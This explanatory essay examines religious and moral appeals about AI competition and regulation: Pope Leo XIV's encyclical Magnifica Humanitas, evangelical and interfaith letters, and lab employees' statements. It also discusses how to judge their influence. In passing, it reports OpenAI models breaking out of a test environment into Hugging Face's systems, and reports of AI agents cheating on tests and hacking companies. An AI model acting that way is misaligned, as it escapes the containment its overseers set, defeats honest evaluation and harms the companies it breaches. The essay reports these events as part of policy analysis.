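# Religious and moral voices in debates over AI competition and regulatory gaps

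## Who speaks on AI competition, and how influence can be shown

On 25 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV presented *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on artificial intelligence and the first of his papacy, in the Vatican's Synod Hall. Encyclicals are papal letters that rank among the Catholic Church's weightiest teaching documents. Leo had signed this one ten days earlier, on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, the letter on labour from which Catholic social teaching dates (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV on safeguarding the human person*, 2026). No pope before him had presented an encyclical in person, according to National Catholic Reporter (2026). He took the raised seat in the middle of a long table. Christopher Olah, a 33-year-old atheist and a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, sat at the end of the table,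 according to Aleteia's *What did Anthropic cofounder say at the encyclical presentation?* (2026).

In a speech that Anthropic published as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026), Olah told the cardinals that every leading AI lab works under pressures that can "conflict with doing the right thing": the need to make money, the need to stay at the front of research, geopolitics, and pride and ambition. He asked for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend."

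Pastors, rabbis, interfaith coalitions and secular figures have argued that competition to build powerful AI puts safety, dignity and peace at risk, and that law has not kept up. Others, some of them religious, answer that losing the competition is the greater danger. These speakers all have moral authority, meaning that people heed them on right and wrong although they have no power to compel anyone. It is fairly easy to find out whether people heard them, but much harder to find out whether a company or a legislature acted differently as a result.

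### The terms of the dispute

An AI race is competition between companies or states to build more capable AI first. Critics use the term, but so do others. The Washington Examiner's *Trump floats AI name change at technology summit* reports that President Donald Trump signed three executive orders on AI at a summit called "Winning the AI Race."

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement saying that each company and each country "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" its progress. The text appears in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. A company that slows down alone loses ground to less careful rivals, as Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and it cannot verify that anyone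 else has slowed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer that everyone hold back. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools that would make a deliberate slowdown possible, but they did not ask for the slowdown itself.

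A regulatory gap is a risk or activity that still lacks a binding rule or a body able to enforce one. United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres described this gap at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, saying that AI was "outpacing our collective ability to fully understand it", as quoted by Common Dreams (2026). In October 2026, Pope Leo told a Vatican meeting of AI researchers that the ethical principles are already known but the world lacks institutions to put them into practice, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday, *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026). Leo's view implies that governments could start building those institutions now, whereas Guterres's implies that they need to learn more before they can write good rules.

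Superintelligence is AI that would exceed human ability in nearly every intellectual task. But Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he wanted to rebrand all artificial intelligence as "superintelligence", and that he planned "to encourage it, not rein it in" (Gina Christian, *Experts*, 2026). A politician who praises superintelligence may therefore mean ordinary chatbots, while a petition against it concerns systems that would outthink people.

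Preemption occurs when a national law overrides state or local laws. It has become the main legal dispute over AI regulation in the United States because the states have passed AI laws while Congress has not. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) traces a year of federal attempts to override those laws: an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute. A national law can set a ceiling, which overrides stricter state rules, or a floor, which overrides only weaker ones. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the leading House bill, called for a floor in November 2026. A ceiling that came with few federal rules would widen the regulatory gap.

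### Who speaks, and for whom

The Catholic Church has a central authority, so a pope can settle what it officially teaches. Its central government, the Holy See, takes part in diplomacy as a sovereign body, so he also has envoys. He cannot guarantee that Catholics will agree with him or vote as he wishes, but he can also appeal to people outside the Church. Paul Hedges, a professor of interreligious studies, pointed out in a commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, that Pope Leo argues both from humanity's creation in God's image and from universal human rights. A reader who rejects the first argument can still accept the second. Hedges still thought that in many countries it would be important to hear from religions other than Christianity.

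Evangelical Protestantism, Judaism and Sunni Islam each have no single office that can bind all their followers. In these traditions, an association can speak for its members, as the National Association of Evangelicals did in *Faith leaders oppose federal moratorium on artificial intelligence*. A well-known pastor speaks for himself and, loosely, for those who follow him. Fox News' *Trump signs 'Take It Down' bill providing protections to victims of deep fakes, revenge porn* describes a letter to Trump, organised by Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, in which 18 pastors and faith leaders asked for an advisory council to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. Eighteen signatures are little evidence of how many evangelicals agree, and another 18 pastors would have equal authority to sign a letter taking the opposite position.

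Interfaith coalitions bring together leaders from many traditions. In November 2025 the Word & Wisdom coalition organised a letter asking Congress not to preempt state AI laws. MacKenzie, in *Coalition of Faith Leaders Oppose AI Law Preemption*, counted 43 signatories, including leaders from the National Association of Evangelicals, Mormon Women for Ethical Government and the Jewish Earth Alliance. The list is good evidence that leaders of different faiths agree about one provision in one bill, but it is no evidence of what their congregations think. Separate letters also do not always represent separate judgments. The November letter, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) hosts on its website, opens in almost the same words as one the Logos & Sofia coalition (2025) had sent five months earlier. "Word & Wisdom" is also an English translation of "Logos & Sofia",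 so the same group appears to have revised its earlier letter.

Secular moral figures rely on office or expertise. Guterres heads an institution to which nearly every state belongs, but he cannot command those states. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gathered more than 50,000 signatures in 2025 for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* lists five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time and religious leaders among the signatories. A Nobel prize is a reason to listen to someone about science, but it doesn't authorize them to speak for others. Lab employees are an awkward case because they know the most about the systems but also draw salaries from the companies that build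 them.

### Three claims about races

Opponents of the race often combine three different claims, about power, war and loss of control. Leo combined the first two in the line that most news reports of the presentation picked up, when he said AI must be "disarmed" and freed from the logics that make it "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". "Domination" concerns power, and "death", in an encyclical with strong chapters on armed conflict, largely concerns war. Neither word refers to the worry behind "Pacing the Frontier", which is that AI systems may start designing their successors faster than anyone can understand or control them.

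One claim is that racing cuts safety work, because a developer who expects a rival to launch first will test less or release over the objections of its own staff. Good evidence would show testing periods shrinking when a competitor is close and recovering when it falls behind. An accident is weaker evidence, since a company with no competitors can be careless too. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That showed poor containment, but to blame the race, one would also have to show that OpenAI had skimped on containment because of its rivals.

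*Racing concentrates power.* Staying at the frontier costs so much that few companies can do it, and those few make choices for everyone else. *Pope Leo called AI an 'instrument of domination, exclusion and death'* (Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia, 2026) quotes Leo's objection that a more moral AI does not suffice "if that morality is determined by a few". This could be true even if every system were perfectly safe. The objection is also in tension with the usual remedy for neglected safety, which is rules that slow everybody down. Such rules may protect today's leaders from newcomers, and a race among many companies might spread power more widely than a truce among three.

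*Racing makes war easier.* If machines do the killing, leaders risk less by ordering an attack, and the public gets used to it. Leo called this the "normalization of war". Fear can also lead a state that expects to fall behind to attack while it still can. These two dangers call for different remedies. A treaty against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, would address the weapons but do almost nothing about the commercial contest between labs.

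### A timeline

- **10 May 2025:** Leo raises AI on the third day of his papacy, as The Express Tribune's *Pope Leo calls for AI systems that don't foster divisions* (2026) recalls.
- **23 June 2025:** The Logos & Sofia coalition writes to Congress against a proposed moratorium on state AI laws.
- **1 July 2025:** The US Senate votes 99–1 to remove the moratorium from Trump's tax and spending bill.
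- **24 November 2025:** Forty-three faith leaders ask Congress to keep preemption out of its annual defence bill.
- **11 December 2025:** Trump signs an executive order that creates a task force to challenge state AI laws.
- **25 May 2026:** Leo presents *Magnifica Humanitas*.
- **28 July 2026:** Employees of leading AI companies publish "Pacing the Frontier".
- **3 September 2026:** Sponsors of state laws on frontier AI safety issue a joint statement on the labs' race.
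- **22 September 2026:** Trump tells the UN that he will encourage AI and not rein it in.
- **30 October 2026:** Leo tells AI researchers at the Vatican that institutions are the most urgent need.

### From a statement to a rule

For a moral statement to change a rule, journalists or clergy first have to spread it. It then has to shift public opinion or win its author access to the people who decide, and those people have to write, alter or drop a rule because of it. That final decision is always necessary, though a private meeting can take the place of press coverage.

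**Coverage** is the easiest link to check, because anyone can count articles and see whom they quote. On the day of the presentation, Winfield and colleagues found experts who expected the encyclical to become a benchmark in the AI debate, but forecasts are not evidence of influence. The Catholic News Service report in USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI amid increased reliance* credits the text with significantly boosting the Church's position in the debate, but this is a Catholic agency's view of a Catholic document. Olah's presence may also have drawn some of the coverage, since it was news in itself and some critics took it as a papal stamp of approval for Anthropic.

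To show an effect on **opinion**, a researcher would need to survey the same people before and after the encyclical, or run an experiment in which some participants read an argument under the pope's name and others read it unsigned. The difference between the two groups would measure the elite cue, the signal people take from a known leader when forming a view. A poll in which most people agree with the pope does not show that he influenced them. In November 2025, six months before the encyclical appeared, a letter from the California congresswoman Doris Matsui (2025) cited a Gallup survey in which 80% of US adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security.

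**Access** can be documented through invitations, attendance lists and joint events. The Holy See has met Silicon Valley executives for about a decade in conversations known as the Minerva Dialogues. Meetings show that there was an opportunity to persuade, but either side may have persuaded the other. Leo said that he wrote the encyclical after hearing from scientists, engineers, political leaders, parents and teachers, so a later rule that resembles it may reflect the same engineers' influence through another route. Intermediaries also have interests of their own. Brian Boyd, the Future of Life Institute's US faith liaison, likened Olah's invitation to a pope's audience with a head of state, which does not imply endorsement. Five months later, his organisation co-sponsored the Vatican's October meeting.

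The last link, from opinion or access to the **rule**, is where most claims of influence fail. Four kinds of evidence bear on it.

Timing can rule out influence, since a letter sent after a vote did not sway it, but speaking first proves little. *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'* (Wysocki, 2026) points out that Leo was talking about an "A.I. pause" long before the alarm of September 2026. Many other people were too. The case for influence looks stronger with Anthropic. Within two weeks of the presentation, the company said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier AI, according to *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles to manage the technology* (The Irish Times, 2026), and in July Olah signed "Pacing the Frontier". The simpler reading is that the labs were alarmed by their own work, although the dates would also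 fit the pope persuading Olah and Olah persuading his colleagues. Anthropic's stated reason was that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. The July statement followed the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped to shape the statement's language.

Citation is better evidence, because it shows that a decision-maker knew of the statement and thought it worth using, but the statement may still not have influenced the decision. Matsui's letter, for example, listed faith voices among the opponents of the earlier moratorium, alongside 40 state attorneys general and 260 state lawmakers. Similar wording without a citation is weaker evidence. The lawyer David Scheffer, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pope's Mandate on AI Is a Moral Safeguard for Our Times*, found that the encyclical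 closely echoes established principles of international law, so a treaty clause that resembles the encyclical may come from those principles instead.

Two Catholic experts told Gina Christian that the Church was already helping to shape the discussion of AI. One runs the company behind a Catholic AI service and the other sits on a Vatican working group, so both have reason to see Church influence. A legislator with no religious stake who named the meeting that changed a vote would be far more convincing. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, September 2026), the first causes the sponsors give are the labs' race and reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies.

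The hardest test of influence is to compare the outcome with what would have happened anyway. Congress would have received much the same request twice within a week even if the 43 faith leaders had not written in November 2025. Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) records that more than 250 organisations made it five days before the faith leaders' letter, and the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban on State AI Laws* (2025) shows that 36 attorneys general from both parties made it the day after.

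The Senate vote of July 2025 was 99–1, according to Spiegelstuff's *Technology states fight Trump's AI push* (2025), a blog's copy of a news story. With a margin that large, no single group's letter can have decided the outcome on the floor. Religious pressure might have mattered earlier, while Republican senators were still fighting among themselves over the moratorium. Evidence for that would have to come from the senators and their staff, who could say who met whom and whether anyone changed position afterwards.

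## What the popes have said about the AI race

The popes have asked for several different things on AI. Pope Francis, who led the Catholic Church until his death in April 2025, mainly wanted governments to regulate how people use it. His successor, Pope Leo XIV, kept that request and added an argument about the competition to build AI. Some news reports then said he had made a stronger demand, that companies should develop AI more slowly, but his text only partly supports that reading.

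### Francis and the uses of AI

Every January since 1968, popes have issued a World Day of Peace message addressed to governments as well as Catholics. In his message for 2024, *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, Pope Francis (2023) urged states to adopt a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI. He expected international organisations to help enforce such agreements. He did not say what the treaty should forbid, or why a state with a large AI industry would sign it.

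Pope Francis thought it was not enough to presume that algorithm designers will act ethically, so he wanted bodies to examine the ethical problems and protect the rights of users and anyone else AI affects. He had already made this argument at the Minerva Dialogues in March 2023. He wanted producers, deployers and public authorities to bear clear legal responsibility when AI systems manipulate people or steer their choices. He also asked for human oversight of weapons.

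None of this is an argument about an AI race. The word "compete" occurs once in the message, where Francis hopes that AI will serve human aspirations and "not compete with them". He blames selfishness, the desire for profit and the thirst for power, and warns that knowledge and wealth could accumulate in the hands of a few, but a monopolist could cause all of these harms too.

Francis wrote that human dignity and fraternity should be the criteria for evaluating new technologies "before they are employed", and that a technology that aggravates inequality and conflict can "never count as true progress". By that standard, a country could win an AI race without making progress if the technology it developed made inequality and conflict worse.

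In June 2024 Francis became the first pope to address the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, when he spoke to them about his concerns over AI (The Hill, *Pope Francis raises concerns about AI in first-ever pontiff address to G7*, 2024). Speaking time was short, so he read out only part of his five-page text, but the full version entered the official record (USCCB, *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7*). He called AI "an exciting and fearsome tool" (Pope Francis, *Address of the Holy Father*, 2024). He said its benefits or harm would depend on its use, and asked leaders to safeguard "a space for proper human control" (White, *Pope to G7*, 2024).

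Francis told the G7 leaders that political action was "urgently needed" and that only "a healthy politics" drawing on many sectors and skills could manage the technology. Vatican News (2024) also reported his assurance that the goal was not "stifling human creativity" but sending its energy along new channels. He took the phrase about healthy politics from *Fratelli Tutti*, his 2020 encyclical on human fraternity, and the line about creativity from *Laudato Si'*, his 2015 encyclical on the environment. He seems to have regarded AI as another case of politics failing to direct the economy, and he proposed his usual remedy. The address is hard to read as a call for a slowdown. He was in any case speaking to only one side of the main contest between states, since China does not belong to the G7.

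The longest treatment of AI from Francis's papacy is *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a doctrinal note from the Vatican departments for doctrine and for culture and education. Francis approved the note, but it ranks below an encyclical. Filipović, a German professor of social ethics, describes it as a summary of what the pope and various Vatican authorities had already said about AI. Commonweal observed that the world's press had concentrated on the note's calls for oversight and regulation, while much of the text is about what human intelligence is and why a machine does not have it. The Italian news agency 9colonne summarized the note's practical guidance as using AI only to complement human intelligence and neither treating it as a person nor deifying it.

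The note also says that people should judge each application of AI in its own context, by whether it promotes human dignity and the common good. Because people can't always predict the effects at the start, the Vatican wanted responses "at all levels of society" as those effects become clearer. This method works well for a hospital considering a diagnostic tool. It helps much less with the race, because the labs are competing to build general-purpose systems whose uses nobody can list in advance. Waiting for the effects to become clear also means that rules come after the technology.

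The two dicasteries objected that a few powerful companies control the main AI applications, and they warned that autonomous weapons could set off an arms race. They did not connect these concerns, whereas Leo applied the language of disarmament to commercial AI.

### The argument of *Magnifica Humanitas*

*Magnifica Humanitas* has 42,000 words in five chapters, according to Villanova University's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical, "Magnifica Humanitas"* (2026). AI is its way into a much wider set of subjects, and Global Sisters Report (2026) lists war, modern slavery, wealth inequality and the erosion of democracy among them. The argument about competition occupies only a few paragraphs, and they are some distance apart. Put together, they run roughly as follows:

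1. Private power now exceeds that of many governments (paragraphs 5 and 95).
2. Even the developers of AI systems understand them only in part (98).
3. Norms and institutions lag behind the technology (106).
4. Aligning AI with moral values is not enough if a few people choose the values (107).
5. AI must therefore be "disarmed", which means freeing it from competition for military, commercial or geopolitical dominance (110).

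Leo's claim about private power matters because regulation normally assumes a government stronger than the companies it regulates. The claim is easiest to defend for small and poor states, which could not build a frontier model or force a foreign company to disclose its records. It is weaker for the United States and China, whose governments could restrain the labs on their own territory. But those two governments are also competing with each other, which gives them strong reasons not to use that power. The theologian Léocadie Lushombo described the position of other countries more bluntly, saying that AI "can very easily be colonial" and will probably do more to violate the rights of the Global South (quoted in USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, 2026).

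Paragraph 98 is about how well AI developers understand their own models. Engineers do not write a large model line by line. They train it by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs improve, and nobody can simply read off from those numbers why the model gave a particular answer. Francis made a similar point in 2023, when he wrote that faster and more complex algorithms make it harder to understand why they produced a result, but Leo is talking about the makers themselves. A company that only partly understands its product cannot promise much about how the product will behave, however honest the company is. If that is right, self-regulation has a problem that good intentions do not fix, and someone outside the company has a reason to check the product.

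The gap between technology and law described in paragraph 106 can be closed if lawmakers speed up or the technology slows down. Leo mainly argues for better law. NTD's *Pope Says Slower Pace of Developing AI Might Be Needed* (2026) reports that he wants "robust legal frameworks" and independent oversight. Michigan Public's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026) quotes him as writing that "responsibility must be clearly defined at every stage", from the people who design a system to those who rely on it for decisions. It also reports his argument that moral principles have to enter AI while people are building it, because it is too late once AI has damaged society. That is stricter than *Antiqua et Nova*, which calls for responding to effects as they emerge, although Francis also wanted ethics to enter research from the beginning.

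Alignment, the subject of paragraph 107, is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals and values that people intend. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude using a document it calls a constitution, which describes the values it wants Claude to have. Michigan Public reads the paragraph as a reference to models of this kind, and reports Leo's view that such frameworks still need discussion. Leo is raising a political objection to what engineers usually treat as a technical problem. Technical success would strengthen his objection, because if a model follows its constitution perfectly, the few people who wrote the constitution have more influence over everyone who uses the model.

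It is less clear what would satisfy him. A parliament could debate and approve the values, but to the rest of the world one country's parliament is also a few people. The best answer from either pope is probably in Francis's 2023 message, which asked that debates about AI regulation take account of the poor, the powerless and others who "often go unheard". That would involve more people in choosing the values, but it would not settle what to do when they disagree. They surely would, because the world's moral traditions are far apart on questions that people put to chatbots every day.

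Leo had been using the word "disarming" since the start of his papacy. On the evening of his election in May 2025 he wished the world a peace that is "unarmed and disarming", and four days later he asked journalists to disarm their words. Both times he wanted people to give up an aggressive way of dealing with each other, and he was not asking journalists to stop writing. The same sense fits paragraph 110, where disarming AI means no longer treating it as a means of beating somebody. People could still build and use it. Paragraphs 197 to 200 deal separately with actual weapons.

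Disarming AI is therefore different from slowing it down. A global monopoly might develop AI slowly and still use it to dominate everyone, while public laboratories that shared their results might move fast without seeking to dominate anyone. In practice, disarming AI would often slow it down too, because a company that no longer had to beat its rivals would have less reason to hurry. But one could doubt this prediction about how companies behave and still accept Leo's moral claim.

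The conclusion does not quite follow from the four premises. Someone could agree that companies are powerful, their systems are opaque, law is slow and a few people choose the values, and still conclude that a trustworthy government should win the race and write the rules afterwards. To rule this out, Leo needs a further premise about what technology is for and who should have a say in it, which he takes from scripture and Catholic social teaching.

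### Babel, Nehemiah and the demands on law

Leo contrasts two building projects from the Hebrew Bible. In the eleventh chapter of Genesis, people who share one language start to build a city with a tower meant to reach heaven, to make a name for themselves. God confuses their language, and they abandon the work. Nehemiah, a Jewish official at the Persian court, travels to Jerusalem, finds its walls in ruins and persuades the inhabitants to rebuild them. The third chapter of his book is mostly a list of who repaired which section, including priests, goldsmiths, perfume-makers and many people who repaired the section in front of their own house.

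Babel represents builders who want greatness and answer to nobody, while in Jerusalem everybody shares the work and has a reason to do it properly. Leo clearly wants people to continue building, since he asked his listeners when he presented the letter to keep building "the worksite of our time", as quoted on the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Magnifica Humanitas* page.

Two details of the Nehemiah story bear on the race, whether or not Leo had them in mind. The inhabitants finished the wall in 52 days, so speed does not distinguish good building from bad in this pair of stories. And partway through the work, Nehemiah stopped to deal with a complaint that rich families were seizing the fields of poor ones over unpaid debts, and made the rich swear to return them. He did not treat the urgency of the project as a reason to put off enforcing fair rules.

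The comparison works better for how Nehemiah's people built than for what they built, which was a defensive wall against hostile neighbours. The builders kept weapons to hand, and anyone who thinks democracies have to win the AI race to protect themselves could claim the story with some justice. Francis, however, criticised the "culture of walls" in his 2023 message.

The principles of the common good and subsidiarity bring these images closer to a political programme. The Second Vatican Council, the assembly of bishops that met from 1962 to 1965, defined the common good as the social conditions that allow groups and individuals to reach their own fulfilment. It is wider than one company's profit or one country's lead because it includes the people who lose from them. Companies have no general duty to look after the common good, but Catholic teaching gives the state that duty. So if AI affects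 everyone's conditions of life, public authorities have to set the terms on which companies develop it, and a government that treats AI mainly as a way to beat a rival is neglecting part of its job.

Subsidiarity then helps determine which public authority should act. Decisions belong at the most local level able to make them well. When Pope Pius XI gave the principle its classic form in 1931, he was worried that large associations, and above all the state, would take over what smaller ones could do for themselves. Leo's claim about private power extends that worry to companies. A company that sets the terms on which thousands of schools use AI takes a decision away from teachers and parents, just as an overbearing ministry would.

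Subsidiarity also requires problems to go to a higher level when lower ones can't handle them, which is what matters most for competition. A school can decide whether its pupils use a chatbot, but neither a school nor most governments can do anything about a contest between American and Chinese labs. Dealing with that contest ultimately requires agreement between states. A Catholic who takes subsidiarity seriously could therefore consistently want both local control over the use of AI and international rules for its development.

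### Slower adoption or slower development

After the encyclical came out, Statement's *Pope Leo XIV's Encyclical to Tech Giants* reported that Leo had called on governments and technology companies to slow the pace of AI development. NTD's headline likewise had the pope saying that a slower pace of "developing" AI might be needed. The passage that NTD went on to quote, from paragraph 106, has a different verb. Leo wrote there of "even, at times, a slower pace in adopting AI". (NTD also called the letter the Vatican's first entry into the AI debate, which overlooks everything Francis said, as well as the Rome Call, a pledge on AI ethics that technology companies signed in 2020.)

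Adoption means that employers, schools, hospitals and governments start using AI, and development means that labs build more capable systems. A hospital can put off buying an AI system without asking anyone, and it usually loses little if other hospitals go ahead. But a lab that puts off its next model may lose ground to a rival. Slower adoption would cut the labs' income and might eventually slow development, but a lab with patient investors could keep training bigger models for years while its customers hesitated.

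Paragraph 106 is cautiously worded in other respects too. The words "even" and "at times" limit the point to some cases. Leo writes that *calling for* prudence, rigorous evaluation and sometimes slower adoption "does not mean opposing progress", so he is defending people who make such calls. Michigan Public reads the sentence as a reply to executives who resist restrictions. Leo obviously sympathises with the calls, but he does not tell any particular company or government to slow down here.

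Leo's sentence has a close precedent in paragraph 191 of *Laudato Si'*, where Francis told people who accuse environmentalists of standing in the way of progress that a decrease in the pace of production and consumption can at times lead to another form of progress. Leo's sentence has nearly the same structure, including the words "at times", but it mentions only use, while Francis named both production and consumption. One word may not mean much in a letter of this length, and Leo might have accepted "developing" if someone had suggested it. Still, a writer who wanted to ask for slower development had an obvious model in Francis's sentence.

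Paragraph 107 best supports the press summary. In it, Leo speaks of politics able to slow things down, and he does not limit this to adoption, so political institutions with that ability could also use it on the labs. But he asks for the ability without saying that governments should use it now, or on which systems. "Pacing the Frontier", which lab employees signed two months later, takes a similar position. Other demands in the letter would slow development as a side effect. For example, rigorous evaluation and defining who is responsible at each stage both take time.

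Campaigners have read more into the text than it supports. *Let's disarm AI, says Pope Leo*, by PauseAI, a group that wants to halt frontier AI development, describes Leo as expressing "alarm" at the "remarkable pace at which these systems are developing". The phrase about pace comes from paragraph 98, which uses it to warn that statements about AI may soon be out of date. PauseAI also quotes Leo's sentence "Never has humanity had such power over itself" as evidence that he thinks AI differs in kind from earlier technology. That sentence first appeared in *Laudato Si'*, where Francis was writing about nuclear energy, biotechnology, information technology and genetics together. The group is more accurate when it says that Leo worried about the speed of technological growth compared with the slower development of norms and institutions, which is the argument of paragraph 106.

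Cardinal Michael Czerny, who heads the Vatican department for human development, also talked about pace, as the headline writers did. At the presentation he called the pace of the technology unparalleled, USCCB reported. A journalist who heard that and then read "a slower pace" could easily confuse the two.

By September 2026 the stronger reading had become common. Winfield, in *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'*, wrote that the encyclical had called for "a slowdown of the technology", which could mean slower adoption, slower development or both. Wysocki used the even stronger phrase "A.I. pause". By then several AI companies, including Anthropic, were asking for slower development, which may have influenced how people remembered the May encyclical. The two Catholic experts who spoke to Christian thought these appeals deserved attention,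 but they were referring to appeals from AI industry leaders.

Leo moved somewhat closer to the labs' concerns that month. On the flight home from France, a reporter asked what the United States and China in particular should do to prevent AI from posing catastrophic risks. He called it a problem "we need to sit down and talk about" and said the worries of AI specialists should be taken seriously, despite President Trump calling them a hoax. Winfield quotes him inviting political leaders, AI leaders and social organisations to meet and look at what might be coming. He said he was not in "panic mode". In the remarks she quotes, he does not ask for a slowdown of either kind.

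A fair summary of *Magnifica Humanitas* is that Leo defended slower adoption in some cases and wanted politics to be capable of slowing AI down more generally. It would be wrong to call this a demand for slower development, because he had not decided that this ability should be used. The distinction matters when measuring his influence. If governments agreed to slow frontier development, they would be using a power Leo said they should have, but they would not be adopting a policy from the encyclical.

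The letter's paragraphs on private power, partial understanding, institutional lag, values and disarmament do not claim that competition makes companies test less or neglect safety work. One could argue this from Leo's points, since developers who only partly understand their systems need to evaluate them carefully, but may not want to wait if they are chasing commercial dominance. Leo does not make that argument, though, or offer evidence that companies behave this way. Olah came closer to it at the presentation, when he spoke of the pressures on AI labs.

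Leo objects to AI as a means of domination, so his argument would still stand if a study found that competition had no effect on safety. His case is less useful to campaigners, however, because he has given them no facts about testing to quote in a hearing.

### Criteria and statutes

Doug Burgum, the US Secretary of the Interior, told Fox Business that he "didn't know that tech editorializing was part of the role of being pope". America (2026) called this a classic "stay in your lane" reply and found it condescending. The reply is also weak, because popes have been writing about wages, property and factory work since 1891. Whether private companies have more power than many governments also does not depend on who points it out. Burgum would have a better case if Leo had made detailed technical claims, but the argument's main technical claim is that developers only partly understand their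 systems, and many developers say the same.

A better objection is that the letter names few enforceable measures. To act on it, a legislator would need to know which systems a law should cover, who should inspect them, what should happen to a company that fails, and by what date. Outside the passages on weapons, Leo calls for legal frameworks, independent oversight and clear responsibility, which almost any government could say it already has or is working on. Francis had at least named an instrument, the binding treaty, though he didn't specify what it should contain.

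The usual reply is that an encyclical sets criteria and leaves statutes to legislators. In presenting the letter, the Vatican's Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development similarly describes human dignity as "the criterion to orient technical progress". The principle of subsidiarity also supports this reply, since a pope who drafted one AI law for every country would be taking decisions that belong to people who know local conditions better. So does the precedent Leo XIV chose for himself. In *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII wrote that a wage should be enough to support a frugal worker, but he gave no figure, and he preferred that workers' associations or similar boards settle questions such as working hours so that the state would not interfere unduly. Parliaments later wrote the details and disagreed about them.

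That reply only helps if the criteria rule something out, and some of Leo's do. A law that let developers pass all liability on to their customers would fail his requirement that there be responsibility at every stage, because designers would bear none. A company that wrote its model's values in private would fail the test in paragraph 107, however admirable the values were. A legislator could check for either failure by reading the bill or the company's procedures.

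Disarmament is much harder to apply. A court can find out whether a developer evaluated a model before releasing it more easily than whether a company or government is building AI to dominate others, which few would admit. Someone drafting a law based on paragraph 110 would need an observable proxy for motive, such as market share, secrecy about safety findings or exclusive contracts with armed forces. Each proxy would catch some developers with good motives and miss some with bad ones, and two legislators who fully agreed with the encyclical could easily choose different ones.

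## Other religious and moral appeals for restraint

Leo wanted politics to be able to slow AI down, but he did not name a system that nobody should build. Several evangelical, Jewish and secular figures have said that nobody should build superintelligence. Some of them also want the United States to win the AI race, and it isn't clear that the two positions are consistent.

### The evangelical letter of May 2025

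Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, the ministers who asked President Trump for an advisory council on AI, wrote to him on 21 May 2025 as political allies. Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* reports that Moore had served on an evangelical board for Trump's first campaign and that Rodriguez had spoken at the 2017 inauguration. Representatives of the Future of Life Institute shared the letter with journalists and the institute hosted it on its website, though this does not show that the institute wrote it. The institute campaigns against a race to superintelligence, whereas Moore and Rodriguez wrote "There is no alternative. We must win" about the AI race.

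Moore and Rodriguez wanted the AI revolution to accelerate "responsibly" rather than slow down, with rapid work on tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, but without "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". The full text is on the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025) page.

Whether these wishes are compatible depends on the goal of the race. Perrigo describes Trump's policy as a race with China to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task better than a human expert. The United States could not win that race without building something close to what Moore and Rodriguez oppose. They seem to have had in mind a race for useful tools, which a country could win without building an autonomous superhuman system. Even someone who cares only about national power has a reason to agree with them,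 because a machine that nobody can control does not benefit the country that builds it first.

In practice the two races are hard to separate. The labs train general-purpose models, and improvements that make a model better at medical research often also make it better at working on its own. The letter also lacks a plan for China. If a Chinese lab built an uncontrollable machine, Americans could suffer even if their own companies had held back, so American restraint would have to come with an international agreement. A presidential advisory council can only recommend such an agreement.

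Moore told The Christian Post in *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council* that he was "both an AI accelerationist and also an AI alarmist". He was worried about uncontrollable machines, but also about repeating the history of nuclear power, which he said the United States had stopped building for 30 years because of "bad, paranoid policy". He wanted the council to be non-partisan, independent of lobbyists and concerned mainly with social and ethical questions rather than economic or security dominance. It would have given Trump some advisers with no stake in rapid AI development. Trump could still have sided with his AI czar, David Sacks, who had warned that regulation would threaten America's position in the race.

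### Two statements on one day

On 22 October 2025, Moore signed two statements that took a stricter position. One was a joint statement on AI ethics, signed by Christian and Jewish participants at a two-day summit in Rome of about 40 religious leaders, academics and AI specialists, Deseret News (2025) reported. The American Security Foundation organised both the summit and the joint statement, according to the Ethics and Public Policy Center's *EPPC President Ryan T. Anderson and Fellow Carter Snead* (2025). The other statement he signed was the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, launched the same day.

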